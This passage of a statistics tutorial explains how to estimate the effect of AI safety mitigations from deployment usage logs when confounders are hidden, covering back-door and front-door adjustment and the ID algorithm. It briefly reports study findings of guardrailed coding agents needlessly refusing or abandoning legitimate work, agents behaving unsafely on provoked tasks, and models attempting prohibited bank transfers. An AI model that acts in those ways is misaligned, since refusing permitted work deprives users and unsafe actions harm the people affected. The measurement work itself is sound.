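# Estimating the effect of safety mitigations from the usage logs of deployed AI models when confounders are hidden

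## Why usage logs can mislead about whether a mitigation works

Companies that run large language models keep usage logs, which typically record each request, the model's output, the settings in force and some trace of what happened afterwards, such as a user rating, an abuse report or a suspended account. The settings include safety mitigations such as content filters, usage limits and stricter system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The model's provider controls some of these, and the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model, controls others. Because operators make different choices, the logs contain many cases with a given mitigation and many without it. An obvious way to find out whether the mitigation works is to compare the two groups.

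Judging whether a mitigation works from usage logs, when nobody assigned it at random, is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. The main obstacle is confounding, which occurs when some factor, called a confounder, influences both who gets the mitigation and what happens next. The groups with and without the mitigation would then have had different outcomes even if it did nothing. A hidden confounder is one that the logs don't record.

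### An invented population

The following population is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Half the accounts on a platform serve risky users (U = 1) and half serve others (U = 0). Each account sends one sensitive request. Operators can switch on a strict safety prompt (T = 1), and because they have some idea of who their customers are, they do so for 80% of the risky accounts and 20% of the others. The model refuses the request (M = 1) 60% of the time with the prompt on and 20% of the time with it off, whichever kind of account is asking. Harm (Y = 1) then follows with these probabilities:

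- risky account, model complied: 0.40
- risky account, model refused: 0.20
- other account, model complied: 0.10
- other account, model refused: 0.05

A risky account with the prompt on therefore ends in harm with probability 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.28. Calculating the other combinations the same way and applying the probabilities to 10,000 accounts gives this table.

| Accounts | Prompt on | Harm | Rate | Prompt off | Harm | Rate |
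| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 4,000 | 1,120 | 0.28 | 1,000 | 360 | 0.36 |
| Other | 1,000 | 70 | 0.07 | 4,000 | 360 | 0.09 |
| All | 5,000 | 1,190 | 0.238 | 5,000 | 720 | 0.144 |

The prompt lowers the harm rate by 8 percentage points among risky accounts and by 2 points among the others. An analyst whose logs lack U can compute only the bottom row, where the harm rate is 0.238 with the prompt and 0.144 without it, so the prompt appears to raise the harm rate by 9.4 points. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because operators put the prompt mostly where harm was already likely.

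Logs of deployed models have the same problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that picks which model answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than the smaller one.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT use through both its logs and a randomised trial, and the results differed. For the logs, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic detectors of emotional cues, such as a user seeking support, over 398,707 conversations. Most detectors fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text for 28 days, and among the 981 who completed it, the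 researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues. They explain the difference by saying that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. Part of the gap could also arise because the trial's participants were paid and many worked through set topics, so they may have behaved less naturally than ordinary users. Voice is a product feature and not a mitigation, but the example shows that a ratio taken from logs can be far off as an estimate of a feature's effect.

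### Potential outcomes and the average causal effect

Notation for outcomes that did not happen helps define what the analyst of the invented population should have computed. Each account has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the prompt on and Y(0) with the prompt off. The log contains only one of them. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and describe causal inference as a missing-data problem, since at least one potential outcome is missing for every unit.

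The effect on a single account is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe. Averages are more tractable. The average causal effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

the mean outcome if every account had the prompt minus the mean outcome if none had it. In the invented population, E[Y(1)] is the harm rate with the prompt on, averaged over a population that is half risky: 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.175. Likewise E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.225. The prompt cuts harm by 5 points.

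This notation relies on two assumptions. The first, consistency, is that an account that had the prompt on shows its Y(1), which requires "the prompt" to mean the same thing everywhere. The second is that one account's outcome does not depend on whether another account had the prompt. This would fail if a user who was refused on one service repeated the request on another.

The raw comparison misleads because it averages over two different populations. Wang and colleagues write the mean outcome among treated units as an average weighted by each kind of unit's share of the treated, and the mean among untreated units as an average weighted by shares of the untreated. 80% of accounts with the prompt on are risky, so their harm rate is 6.3 points above the true E[Y(1)]. Only 20% of accounts with the prompt off are risky, so their harm rate is 8.1 points below the true E[Y(0)]. Confounding therefore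 adds 14.4 points to the true effect of −5, and the analyst sees a difference of +9.4 points.

### Causal graphs and back-door adjustment

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, an arrow between two nodes represents a possible direct effect, and a missing arrow represents the stronger claim that there is no direct effect. The graph for the invented population has four arrows: T → M, M → Y, U → T and U → Y. There is no arrow from T to Y because the prompt changes harm only by changing whether the model refuses, and none from U to M because refusal rates are the same for both kinds of account.

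Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, draw nearly the same graph for users who choose between language models, with the chosen model in the place of T, its output in the place of M and logged context added. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more kindly, so that taste plays the part of U. (When U is hidden, the usual practice is to drop it and join T and Y by a two-headed arrow, which makes the drawing an acyclic directed mixed graph.)

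T and Y are associated along two paths in this graph. The path T → M → Y carries the effect of the prompt. The path T ← U → Y carries the confounding; it is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into T. Comparing only accounts with the same value of U blocks it. In general, a set of logged variables X satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path from T to Y and contains nothing that T affects. The average causal effect then equals

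Σₓ P(X = x) × { E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x] }.

This is the back-door adjustment formula. It compares outcomes with and without the mitigation inside each group, then averages the differences, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. If the logs recorded U, the calculation would give the correct effect, 0.5 × (0.28 − 0.36) + 0.5 × (0.07 − 0.09) = −0.05.

An analyst can easily neglect the clause about things that T affects and adjust for refusals, which the logs contain. Among refused requests, the harm rate is 0.17 with the prompt on and 0.08 with it off; among requests the model complied with, the rates are 0.34 and 0.16. Refusals make up 40% of requests, so the adjusted difference is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.144. The prompt now appears to raise the harm rate by 14.4 percentage points, which is worse than the raw comparison, because holding refusals fixed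 removes the prompt's whole benefit and leaves only the confounding. Refusals can be used in a different formula. Bhattacharya, Nabi and Shpitser (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables*, cite the front-door graph, which has the shape of this example, as perhaps the simplest case where the effect can be computed even though no set of variables is valid for adjustment.

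The adjustment formula rests on three conditions, which *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) sets out. Consistency is one. Another is ignorability: among units with the same X, who gets the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. This is what the back-door criterion guarantees if the graph is right. The last is overlap, also called positivity. For back-door adjustment it means that

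0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

for every x that occurs in the population, so that each kind of unit appears both with and without the mitigation. If operators had switched the prompt on for every risky account, the logs would contain no risky account without it, and the 0.36 in the table would have no data behind it.

### Adjusting when the confounder is missing

Real logs contain many variables related to U, but adjusting for them may remove only part of the bias. Suppose the invented population's logs include a label X, such as the operator's declared industry, that matches the account's true type 80% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the prompt, the refusals and the harm. Applying the adjustment formula to X gives +5.6 points. This is closer to the truth than +9.4, but it has the wrong sign because, among accounts with the same label, risky accounts are still more likely to have the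 prompt on. A label that is right 90% of the time gives +1.7 points. At 95%, the estimate is −1.1 points, which has the right sign but still misses most of the benefit.

In this example, adjusting for an imperfect proxy for U reduces the confounding but does not remove it, and an analyst cannot tell from the logs alone how much is left. If the estimate fell from 9.4 to 5.6, the analyst would not know whether adjusting for another variable would move it to 5 or to −5. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT does not collect much of what they wanted to control for, such as gender and prior familiarity with AI. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for back-door adjustment in routing data.

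### Three sources of error

An estimate computed from usage logs can differ from a mitigation's true effect for three reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

Identification error arises when the quantity the analyst targets is not the causal effect. An effect is identified if, given the assumed graph, the distribution of the logged variables determines it. If the graph is wrong, or the chosen formula does not follow from it, even unlimited data gives the wrong number. Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*, a guide for medical studies, call the difference between the quantity the analyst targets and the causal effect the causal gap. In the invented population, the raw comparison has a causal gap of 14.4 points.

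Estimation error arises when the formula is right but the fitted models used in it are wrong. With a single yes-or-no confounder, the analyst can count records and doesn't need a fitted model. When X includes the text of a conversation, no two records match, so the analyst has to estimate E[Y | T, X] with a regression.

Sampling noise comes from having a limited number of records, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about 7.9 to 10.9 points. With a million accounts, it runs from about 9.2 to 9.6. Both intervals exclude the true value of −5, but the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

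Double robustness addresses only estimation error. A doubly robust estimator for back-door adjustment combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets the treatment, and it converges to the right answer if either model is correct. Suppose the logs did contain U, and the analyst fitted an outcome model that ignored it but a treatment model that correctly gave each account an 80% or 20% chance of the prompt, depending on U. The doubly robust estimate would still converge to −5 points. If the logs omit U, the best treatment model gives every account a 50% chance of the prompt, and the best outcome model predicts 0.238 with the prompt and 0.144 without it. Both models describe the logged data correctly, but the doubly robust estimate is +9.4 points.

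In *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding*, Genbäck and de Luna (2017) formally split the bias of an estimator into a part due to a wrong outcome model and a part due to unobserved confounding. They show that the doubly robust correction removes the first part but still leaves bias from confounding. In their simulations, they measured hidden confounding by the correlation it induces between treatment and outcome after accounting for the observed variables. When this correlation was about 0.1 or higher, confounding damaged the estimates more than a severely misspecified outcome model did.

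They also applied the method to survey data on 12,842 women to ask whether regular meals slow the loss of grip strength. The doubly robust estimates were positive and statistically significant, but allowing for a correlation of just 0.02 in either direction made the result inconclusive.

The largest test of this point comes from advertising, where platforms also decide who gets a treatment by rules that outsiders cannot reconstruct. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, set aside the control groups, and tried to recover the experimental results by comparing users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who did not. They had more than 5,000 logged features per user and about 7.9 billion observations. Their better method was double machine learning, which, like a doubly robust estimator, models both exposure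 and outcome, using flexible models for each. For early steps such as viewing a page, the median increase due to the advertisement was 29% in the experiments and 83% by double machine learning. For late steps such as a purchase, it was 5% in the experiments and 24% by double machine learning. In roughly four cases out of five, the adjusted estimate was still closer to the experimental result than a plain comparison was.

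Sampling noise cannot explain errors that large in that much data. Poorly fitted models might explain some of them, though Gordon and colleagues used deep learning for both models and judge the trouble to be "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Which user sees an advertisement depends on a real-time auction, and the platform does not usually keep each auction's inputs for later analysis.

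## Stating the question: which mitigation, which unit, which outcome

The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are not well defined until the analyst specifies what the mitigation is, what counts as one unit, and how and when to measure Y. This takes some work in a real product, because settings come in several strengths, change while people are using them, and sometimes act on a single message within a conversation. The providers' documentation helps because it describes who can change each setting and what trace the setting leaves.

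### Who sets the mitigations

Developers choose some mitigations themselves. On the Gemini API, the interface through which programs call Google's Gemini models, a developer can set a blocking threshold in each request for each of five categories, such as harassment and dangerous content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 onwards, so a developer who uses one has turned it on. Protections against a few core harms, such as endangering children, always apply, so no log records what happens without them. When a filter blocks something, the developer receives an error code but not the blocked text.

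On Google's cloud platform, the filter setting affects what a developer can record. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that a filter set to OFF returns no safety scores. The BLOCK_NONE setting also blocks nothing but returns scores, and Google restricts who may use it. A developer using the scores as the outcome would therefore have them for filtered traffic but usually not for unfiltered traffic.

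According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure by default blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or above. Any customer can change the threshold, but only customers Microsoft has approved can turn these filters off. The factors Microsoft considers when approving a customer are probably related to harm too, and an analyst outside Microsoft is unlikely to have data on them. The record is fuller than Google's because Microsoft can return the severity of the content and whether the filter removed it, even at severity levels the customer does not block. Customers attach filters to a deployment (a running copy of a model) or to an agent, but a header in a single request can override the deployment's filter. A log that holds only the deployment's setting will then have the wrong T for some requests.

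In ChatGPT, parents can control some settings for their teenage children. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a safeguard that reduces sensitive content, which is on by default once the two accounts are linked, and quiet hours, which are off by default. The teenager cannot change either setting, but either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI has to store these settings to enforce them, but it is much less likely to have a record of why a family linked its accounts. Parents who are already worried about a child may be more likely to link them.

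Automatic routing selects the model based on the conversation instead of letting the user choose. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch applies message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not disable the routing at the time.

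Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag content) on every request to its strongest models and passes some flagged requests to a weaker one. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists offensive cybersecurity and parts of biology among the triggers. Users can turn the switching off, and each reply after a switch names the model that wrote it. Anthropic also mentions using "account trust signals" to refine the safeguards. An analyst at Anthropic could adjust for those signals, but an operator could not.

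Anthropic's API reports the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined it. A separate field gives the classifier's category. An analyst who is studying the classifier but counts only stop reasons will confuse the mitigation, T, with the model's own refusals, which might be the mediator, M.

### Choosing the unit

The unit determines when T takes its value, which variables come early enough to include in X, and whether one unit's treatment can change another's outcome. The causal graph therefore depends on the choice of unit.

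| Unit | When T takes its value | What can go into X | How one unit can affect another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | When the request arrives | The request and everything before it | A refusal changes what the user writes next |
| Conversation | At the start, if the setting holds throughout | The account's earlier history | The service carries notes or memories forward |
| Account | When the user or parent changes the setting | History before the change | One person uses two accounts |
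| Operator | When the operator changes its product | The operator's earlier traffic | Users move between products |

Using the message as the unit gives many observations, and X can include the text of the current request because the user wrote it before the filter acted. But messages in the same conversation are not independent. With Anthropic's switching, the conversation stays on the weaker model after one flagged request until the user switches back, and the old request can then trigger the classifier again. One flagged request may therefore determine T for many later messages.

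Using the conversation as the unit keeps all of that within one unit, but it causes a timing problem when the mitigation starts partway through. Suppose a router flags 2% of messages at random. It will flag at least one message in about 10% of five-message conversations and about 64% of fifty-message conversations. Comparing conversations that were ever routed with those that never were therefore largely means comparing long conversations with short ones, even though the router chose messages at random. Adjusting for final length does not fix this, because routing also affects length, since a user may give up after a switch.

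The usual remedy is to start follow-up at the first flagged message and compare what happens next with and without the mitigation. This requires flagged messages on which the mitigation did not act. When Anthropic's users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, so an analyst can use the logs to compare switching with pausing, but not with an answer from the stronger model. Overlap fails for that second comparison because the stronger model never answers a flagged request.

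Conversations can also affect each other. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. It presents them as a way to catch risks that emerge only across several conversations. Because the handling of one conversation can therefore change the replies in later ones, the account is a safer unit of analysis than the conversation.

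The account is a good unit for studying parental controls, but the analyst has to be careful about when a control starts and stops applying. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so an open conversation may continue under the old setting for a while. The link between a parent's and a teenager's accounts can also end, either because someone unlinks them or because the teenager turns 18. The analyst can define T as the setting on the day follow-up begins and count later unlinking as one of the ways the control may fail to work. If T instead means keeping the control on throughout, its effect is harder to estimate, because the families who keep it on may be those with the least conflict over it.

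If an operator applies one system prompt or filter to its whole product, the natural unit is the operator, because it made the decision. Ten million messages from 200 operators contain only 200 such decisions, which matters for standard errors. The text of the messages now comes after T as well. Users of a strict product may learn what it lets through and write accordingly, so adjusting for the text risks the same error as adjusting for refusals in the invented population. Messages can also share a setting because of how the software works. In apps built on Google's Firebase platform, the developer sets the filters when creating a model instance, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* states that they last for that instance's lifetime.

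### Several versions under one label

Consistency requires "the mitigation" to mean one thing, but providers often revise their mitigations. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the new classifier reached the company's own apps and platform on 6 August but had not yet reached customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For a time, two people using Fable 5 on the same day could therefore have different versions of the mitigation, depending on their platform.

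Pooling records from two versions of a classifier gives an average that describes neither version. If the old classifier had switched 20% of biology questions and the new one 3%, a log with equal numbers of biology questions from each would show 11.5%. The pooled effect on harm would also describe neither version, and it would change with the share of records from each period.

Sometimes the trigger stays the same and the response changes. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning (OpenAI, 2025). A safeguard's visibility can also change. Anthropic at first sent some Fable 5 requests about developing frontier language models to a less capable model without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that, after AI researchers complained, Anthropic made the switch visible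 and began returning a reason on the API. Users who know about the switch can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, so the visible safeguard may affect behaviour differently even if it flags the same requests. API responses also provide a better record of T after the change.

Several mitigations may be introduced at about the same time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes an updated default model, wider access to crisis hotlines, rerouting and reminders to take breaks, all from around October 2025. A comparison of user behaviour before and after that month could at best estimate the combined effect of these changes.

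An analyst can include the mitigation's version and threshold in the definition of T and split the data wherever either changes. Google makes this easier by not changing the configurable filter after it releases a model version, so the model version also identifies the filter. But comparing two filter versions then also means comparing two models.

### Outcomes that replay can settle

Some outcomes are properties of the model's text, such as whether it refused or gave the address of a crisis line. Anyone with the logged requests and access to the same model version can measure a mitigation's effect on these outcomes by running each request again with the mitigation on and with it off, so causal inference from logs is unnecessary. This gives both potential outcomes for each request, and repeated runs average out the randomness in how models generate text. Hidden differences between users don't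 confound the comparison because both arms contain the same requests.

OpenAI already makes comparisons of this kind on test conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model in sensitive conversations. When OpenAI tested the safety summaries with GPT-5.5 Instant, it found that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI designed those cases to be hard. Replaying a random sample of logged requests would instead give the average effect over actual traffic.

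Replay can extend to an AI agent's actions if the experimenter can reset the agent's environment. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived written guardrails for a coding agent from 461 records of earlier failures. They tested the guardrails on 100 tasks that they had not used to write them, running each task three times with the guardrails and three times without. Every run started from a fresh copy of the same code repository. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Abnormal behaviour occurred in 207 of 300 runs without the guardrails and 80 of 300 with them, a reduction of 42.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.0 to 51.7).

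Three reviewers also labelled each of the 300 guarded runs by the guardrails' effect. They counted 129 safety gains, 32 adverse effects and 139 runs with no effect. The agent also left some legitimate work undone in 29 of the gains, and 25 of the adverse effects consisted only of such lost work. In the other seven, the guardrails introduced new unsafe behaviour. Subtracting these seven from the 129 gains leaves a net safety gain of 122 runs, compared with a difference of 127 between the arms.

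The two figures disagree because the labels are judgements. A guarded run has no single unguarded counterpart, only three other runs of the same task, so a reviewer has to judge what would have happened without the guardrails. The reviewers could also see which runs had guardrails. The difference between the arms is the better estimate of the effect, although it too depends on reviewers who knew the condition. The labels are more useful for showing where the guardrails did harm. The agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 guarded runs and in no unguarded ones. Neither the labels nor the difference between the arms can estimate the effect in ordinary use, because every task contained a trap and all the tasks came from one repository.

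Replay needs the whole input, including the system prompt and any memories or safety summaries. OpenAI keeps the summaries for only a limited time. Replay also stops being faithful after one reply, because if the mitigation changes the model's first answer, the user's next logged message responds to an answer the replayed model never gave.

### Outcomes that depend on what people do next

Replay cannot show whether a refused user gives up, finds the information elsewhere or hurts someone. Answering these questions requires logs or a trial, and most of the errors that follow come from measuring the outcome differently in the two arms.

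Attempted and completed harm are easy to confuse. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models control of a simulated bank whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000. They counted attempted violations in runs where the software blocked prohibited transfers, and completed violations in runs where it let them through. On prompts that required arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of runs without it.

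If the software caught every prohibited transfer, blocking cut completed violations from 41% to zero, even though the two rates side by side seem to show that blocking doubles violations. Yu and colleagues take the gap between the rates as a sign that counting outcomes understates risk, since blocked or failed actions hide attempts. But blocking cannot explain the gap, because the 41% comes from runs in which nothing was blocked. The figures also cover only one model and one type of prompt, and the paper gives the number of scenarios as 50 in one place and 100 in another. The same mistake is easy to make with deployment logs when a filter counts attempts while it is on and a few abuse reports are the only evidence of harm while it is off.

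A second trap is a classifier whose errors differ between arms. If a classifier detects a share s of truly harmful cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true harm rate p appears in the logs as

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate is 5% in both arms and the classifier detects 80% of harmful cases in each. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations with the mitigation off and 6% with it on, perhaps because refusals mention the dangerous subject by name. The measured rates are then 5.9% and 9.7%, so a mitigation with no effect appears to add 3.8 percentage points of harm. Classifier error can also differ between the arms if operators in some countries choose stricter filters, because accuracy may depend on language. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. Reviewers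 can estimate s and f for each arm by scoring a sample of its conversations by hand, with T concealed where possible.

Users who leave cause a different problem, because their records stop. Suppose 40% of 1,000 risky accounts and 10% of 1,000 others will cause harm, which makes 500 harmful accounts, or 25%. A mitigation then drives half the risky accounts to another provider, where they cause as much harm as before, and has no other effect. Of the 1,500 accounts that remain, 300 cause harm, or 20%, so the mitigation appears to have made the remaining users safer. Dividing by all 2,000 original accounts gives 15%, which is a correct figure for harm on the platform and the right one for a provider that only wants to know about its own service. Across the two providers, however, 500 accounts still cause harm. One company's usage logs omit harm on other services, so an analyst who wants to make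 a claim about total harm needs surveys, abuse data from those services or some other outside source.

### A specification to copy

The following wording, with invented details, fixes each of these choices for a strict safety prompt. *The population is all accounts that sent at least one sensitive request to a product built on model version 4.1 between 1 and 30 September 2026. The unit is the account, and follow-up begins at its first such request. T = 1 if version 3 of the operator's strict safety prompt was in force at that moment, and T = 0 if the provider's standard prompt was, whatever the operator did afterwards; accounts under any other prompt are excluded. X contains only variables logged before follow-up began. M = 1 if the model itself refused the first request, not counting blocks by a separate classifier. Y = 1 if, within the next 30 days, reviewers who do not know T confirm that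 the account completed a listed type of harm on this platform, with the same detection procedure in both arms. Accounts that leave stay in the denominator, and harm on other platforms lies outside the claim. The target is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] over this population, with standard errors that allow for operators choosing the prompt for many accounts at once.*

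## Deciding whether the logs can answer the question

After specifying the effect to estimate, the analyst checks whether it is identified. This depends only on the causal graph, so the analyst can check it before looking at any data. If the effect is not identified, two worlds with different effects could produce exactly the same logs.

Judea Pearl published the front-door criterion in 1995, together with the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed data. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, point out that the rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, so they did not yet amount to an algorithm. Jin Tian and Pearl took the decisive step towards one in 2002, when they showed that the distribution of the logged variables splits into factors, one for each group of variables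 connected by hidden common causes. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl turned this result into the ID algorithm, a seven-line recursive procedure. The same year, Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta presented *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (posted online in 2012), which proves that the do-calculus can derive a formula for every identified effect. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, rebuilt the ID algorithm around a single operation called fixing, which cut its statement from two pages to one line.

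These algorithms are sound, meaning that any formula they return is correct if the graph is correct. They are also complete, meaning that when they return no formula, no other method can find one without assumptions beyond the graph.

### Removing the hidden variables from the graph

Suppose an analyst draws this graph for a strict safety prompt T, refusal M and harm Y:

- U, the kind of customer the operator serves, influences T and Y.
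- T changes H, the model's internal assessment of the request, and H influences M.
- M influences Y.
- A, the operator's caution, influences T and the number of support tickets, S.
- B, how bluntly the user words the request, influences M and S.

The logs contain only T, M and Y. Latent projection removes the other five variables and redraws the graph as an ADMG, following two rules that Guo and Nabi (2024) state in *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables*:

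- Draw V → W if the full graph has an arrow from V to W, or a chain of arrows leading from V to W through hidden variables only.
- Draw V ↔ W if the full graph has a path between V and W that passes through hidden variables only, has an arrowhead at each end, and contains no collider. A collider is a variable where two arrowheads on the path meet, as at S in A → S ← B.

The chain T → H → M therefore becomes T → M, the arrow M → Y stays, and the path T ← U → Y becomes T ↔ Y. The path T ← A → S ← B → M adds no edge because S is a collider. Caution and blunt wording both produce support tickets, but that does not make the prompt and refusals vary together. The resulting ADMG, T → M → Y with T ↔ Y, is the front-door graph. If B had also influenced Y, the path M ← B → Y would have added M ↔ Y.

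Infinitely many graphs with hidden variables have the same projection. Richardson and colleagues prove that all these graphs share the same identifying formulas, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many hidden factors there are or what values they take. But the analyst must defend every missing arrow. Leaving out M ↔ Y, for instance, means claiming that no unlogged factor influences both refusal and harm.

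### Districts and kernels

A district consists of a variable and every other variable connected to it by a path of two-headed arrows. Tian and Pearl call this a c-component. A variable with no two-headed arrows is a district by itself. The front-door graph has two districts, {T, Y} and {M}.

The distribution of the logged variables is a product with one factor for each district. For the front-door graph this is

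P(T, M, Y) = P(M | T) × [ P(T) P(Y | T, M) ].

Each factor is a kernel, a function that gives a probability distribution over some variables for every setting of others. Conditional probabilities are kernels, but some kernels do not come from ordinary conditioning. The factor in square brackets is a distribution over T and Y for each value of M, but it differs from P(T, Y | M). In the first section's invented population, half the accounts have the prompt on. The share is also one half in this kernel, whatever the value of M. Under P(T, Y | M), it is 75% among requests the model refused, because the prompt causes refusals.

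The kernel describes how T and Y would be distributed if someone set M by making the model refuse or comply regardless of the prompt. In general, a district's kernel describes how its variables would be distributed if someone set all the variables outside it.

### Fixing a variable

The analyst obtains further kernels by fixing variables one at a time. A variable is fixable if its district contains none of its descendants, meaning the other variables that it affects directly or indirectly. Fixing it changes both the graph and the distribution:

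- In the graph, erase every arrow that points at the variable, including two-headed ones, and treat the variable as a constant from then on.
- In the distribution, divide by the probability of the variable given its Markov blanket, which consists of the rest of its district and the parents of everything in that district (a variable's parents are those with an arrow into it).

The division removes the process that set the variable's value, as an outside intervention would. If the variable has no outgoing arrows, fixing it is the same as summing over its values.

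In the front-door graph, T is not fixable at first, since Y is both its descendant and a member of its district. M is fixable because it is alone in its district. Fixing M erases T → M and divides by P(M | T), leaving P(T) P(Y | T, M). Now T has no outgoing arrows, so it has become fixable, and fixing it gives a kernel for Y alone:

Σₜ P(T = t) P(Y | T = t, M).

Richardson and colleagues prove that fixing one variable cannot stop another from being fixable, because fixing only removes arrows. The analyst can therefore fix any variable the graph allows, without ever backtracking, until all the required variables are fixed or no permitted step remains. The order does not affect the resulting kernel, provided that every combination of values has positive probability, a condition that *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) states explicitly. This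 condition is a form of overlap, and it matters because fixing divides by probabilities.

### The decision procedure

To decide whether the effect of T on Y is identified, the analyst takes the ADMG through four steps.

1. Delete T and list Y together with every variable that still has a directed path to Y. This leaves out variables that influence Y only through T, which stop mattering once someone sets T.
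2. Keep only the listed variables and the arrows among them, and split this smaller graph into districts.
3. Return to the whole ADMG. For each district found in step 2, try to fix every variable outside it, including T.
4. If this works for every district, multiply the resulting kernels, set T to the value of interest, t, and sum over the listed variables other than Y. The result is the distribution of Y(t), and its mean is E[Y(t)]. If any district is out of reach, report that the effect is not identified.

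Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that in step 3 we need to check only the districts that overlap T's district in the whole ADMG. A hidden common cause of two variables outside T's district therefore never prevents identification.

The ID algorithm gives the same answers by a different method. For the front-door graph, its fourth line splits the problem into one branch for M and another for Y. Its fifth line returns failure when an effect is not identified. Lodato and colleagues give a bound on the number of recursive calls that an identified effect can require. For 20 logged variables, the bound is 402 calls, which a computer can handle easily. The causaleffect package implements the algorithm in both R and Python.

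### Four graphs

The table applies the procedure to four graphs.

| Graph | Variables listed in step 1 | Districts in step 2 | Is step 3 possible? | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T → M → Y, with X → T, X → M and X → Y | X, M, Y | {X}, {M}, {Y} | Yes | Identified |
| T → M → Y, with T ↔ Y | M, Y | {M}, {Y} | Yes | Identified |
| T → M → Y, with T ↔ Y and M ↔ Y | M, Y | {M, Y} | No | Not identified |
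| T → M → Y, with T → Y and T ↔ Y | M, Y | {M}, {Y} | Only for {M} | Not identified |

**No hidden confounding of T.** When logged context X accounts for all the confounding, T is alone in its district and fixable from the start. The three kernels are P(X), P(M | T, X) and P(Y | M, X), so the formula is

E[Y(t)] = Σₓ P(X = x) Σₘ P(M = m | T = t, X = x) E[Y | M = m, X = x].

The inner sum equals E[Y | T = t, X = x], so this is the back-door adjustment formula. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that back-door adjustment using T's Markov blanket works whenever T is fixable. If we added M ↔ Y to this graph, M and Y would be in the same district, but T would still be fixable and adjusting for X would still give the right answer.

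**The front-door graph.** To reach {M}, the analyst sums over Y, which leaves T alone in its district, and then fixes T to get P(M | T). Fixing M and then T gives the kernel for {Y}, as above. Multiplying the two kernels and taking the mean gives the front-door formula:

E[Y(t)] = Σₘ P(M = m | T = t) Σₜ′ P(T = t′) E[Y | T = t′, M = m].

The formula combines two effects, each of which the analyst can estimate from the logs. The first, P(M = m | T = t), is the effect of the prompt on refusals, and it is unconfounded. The second, given by the sum over t′, is the effect of refusals on harm. The prompt confounds this second effect because it influences refusals and is associated with harm through U, but averaging over the prompt's observed distribution removes the confounding. Here t′ ranges over the prompt settings that accounts actually had, while t is the setting whose effect the analyst wants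 to know.

For the invented population, the inner sum uses the four harm rates from the first section, which an analyst can compute without U.

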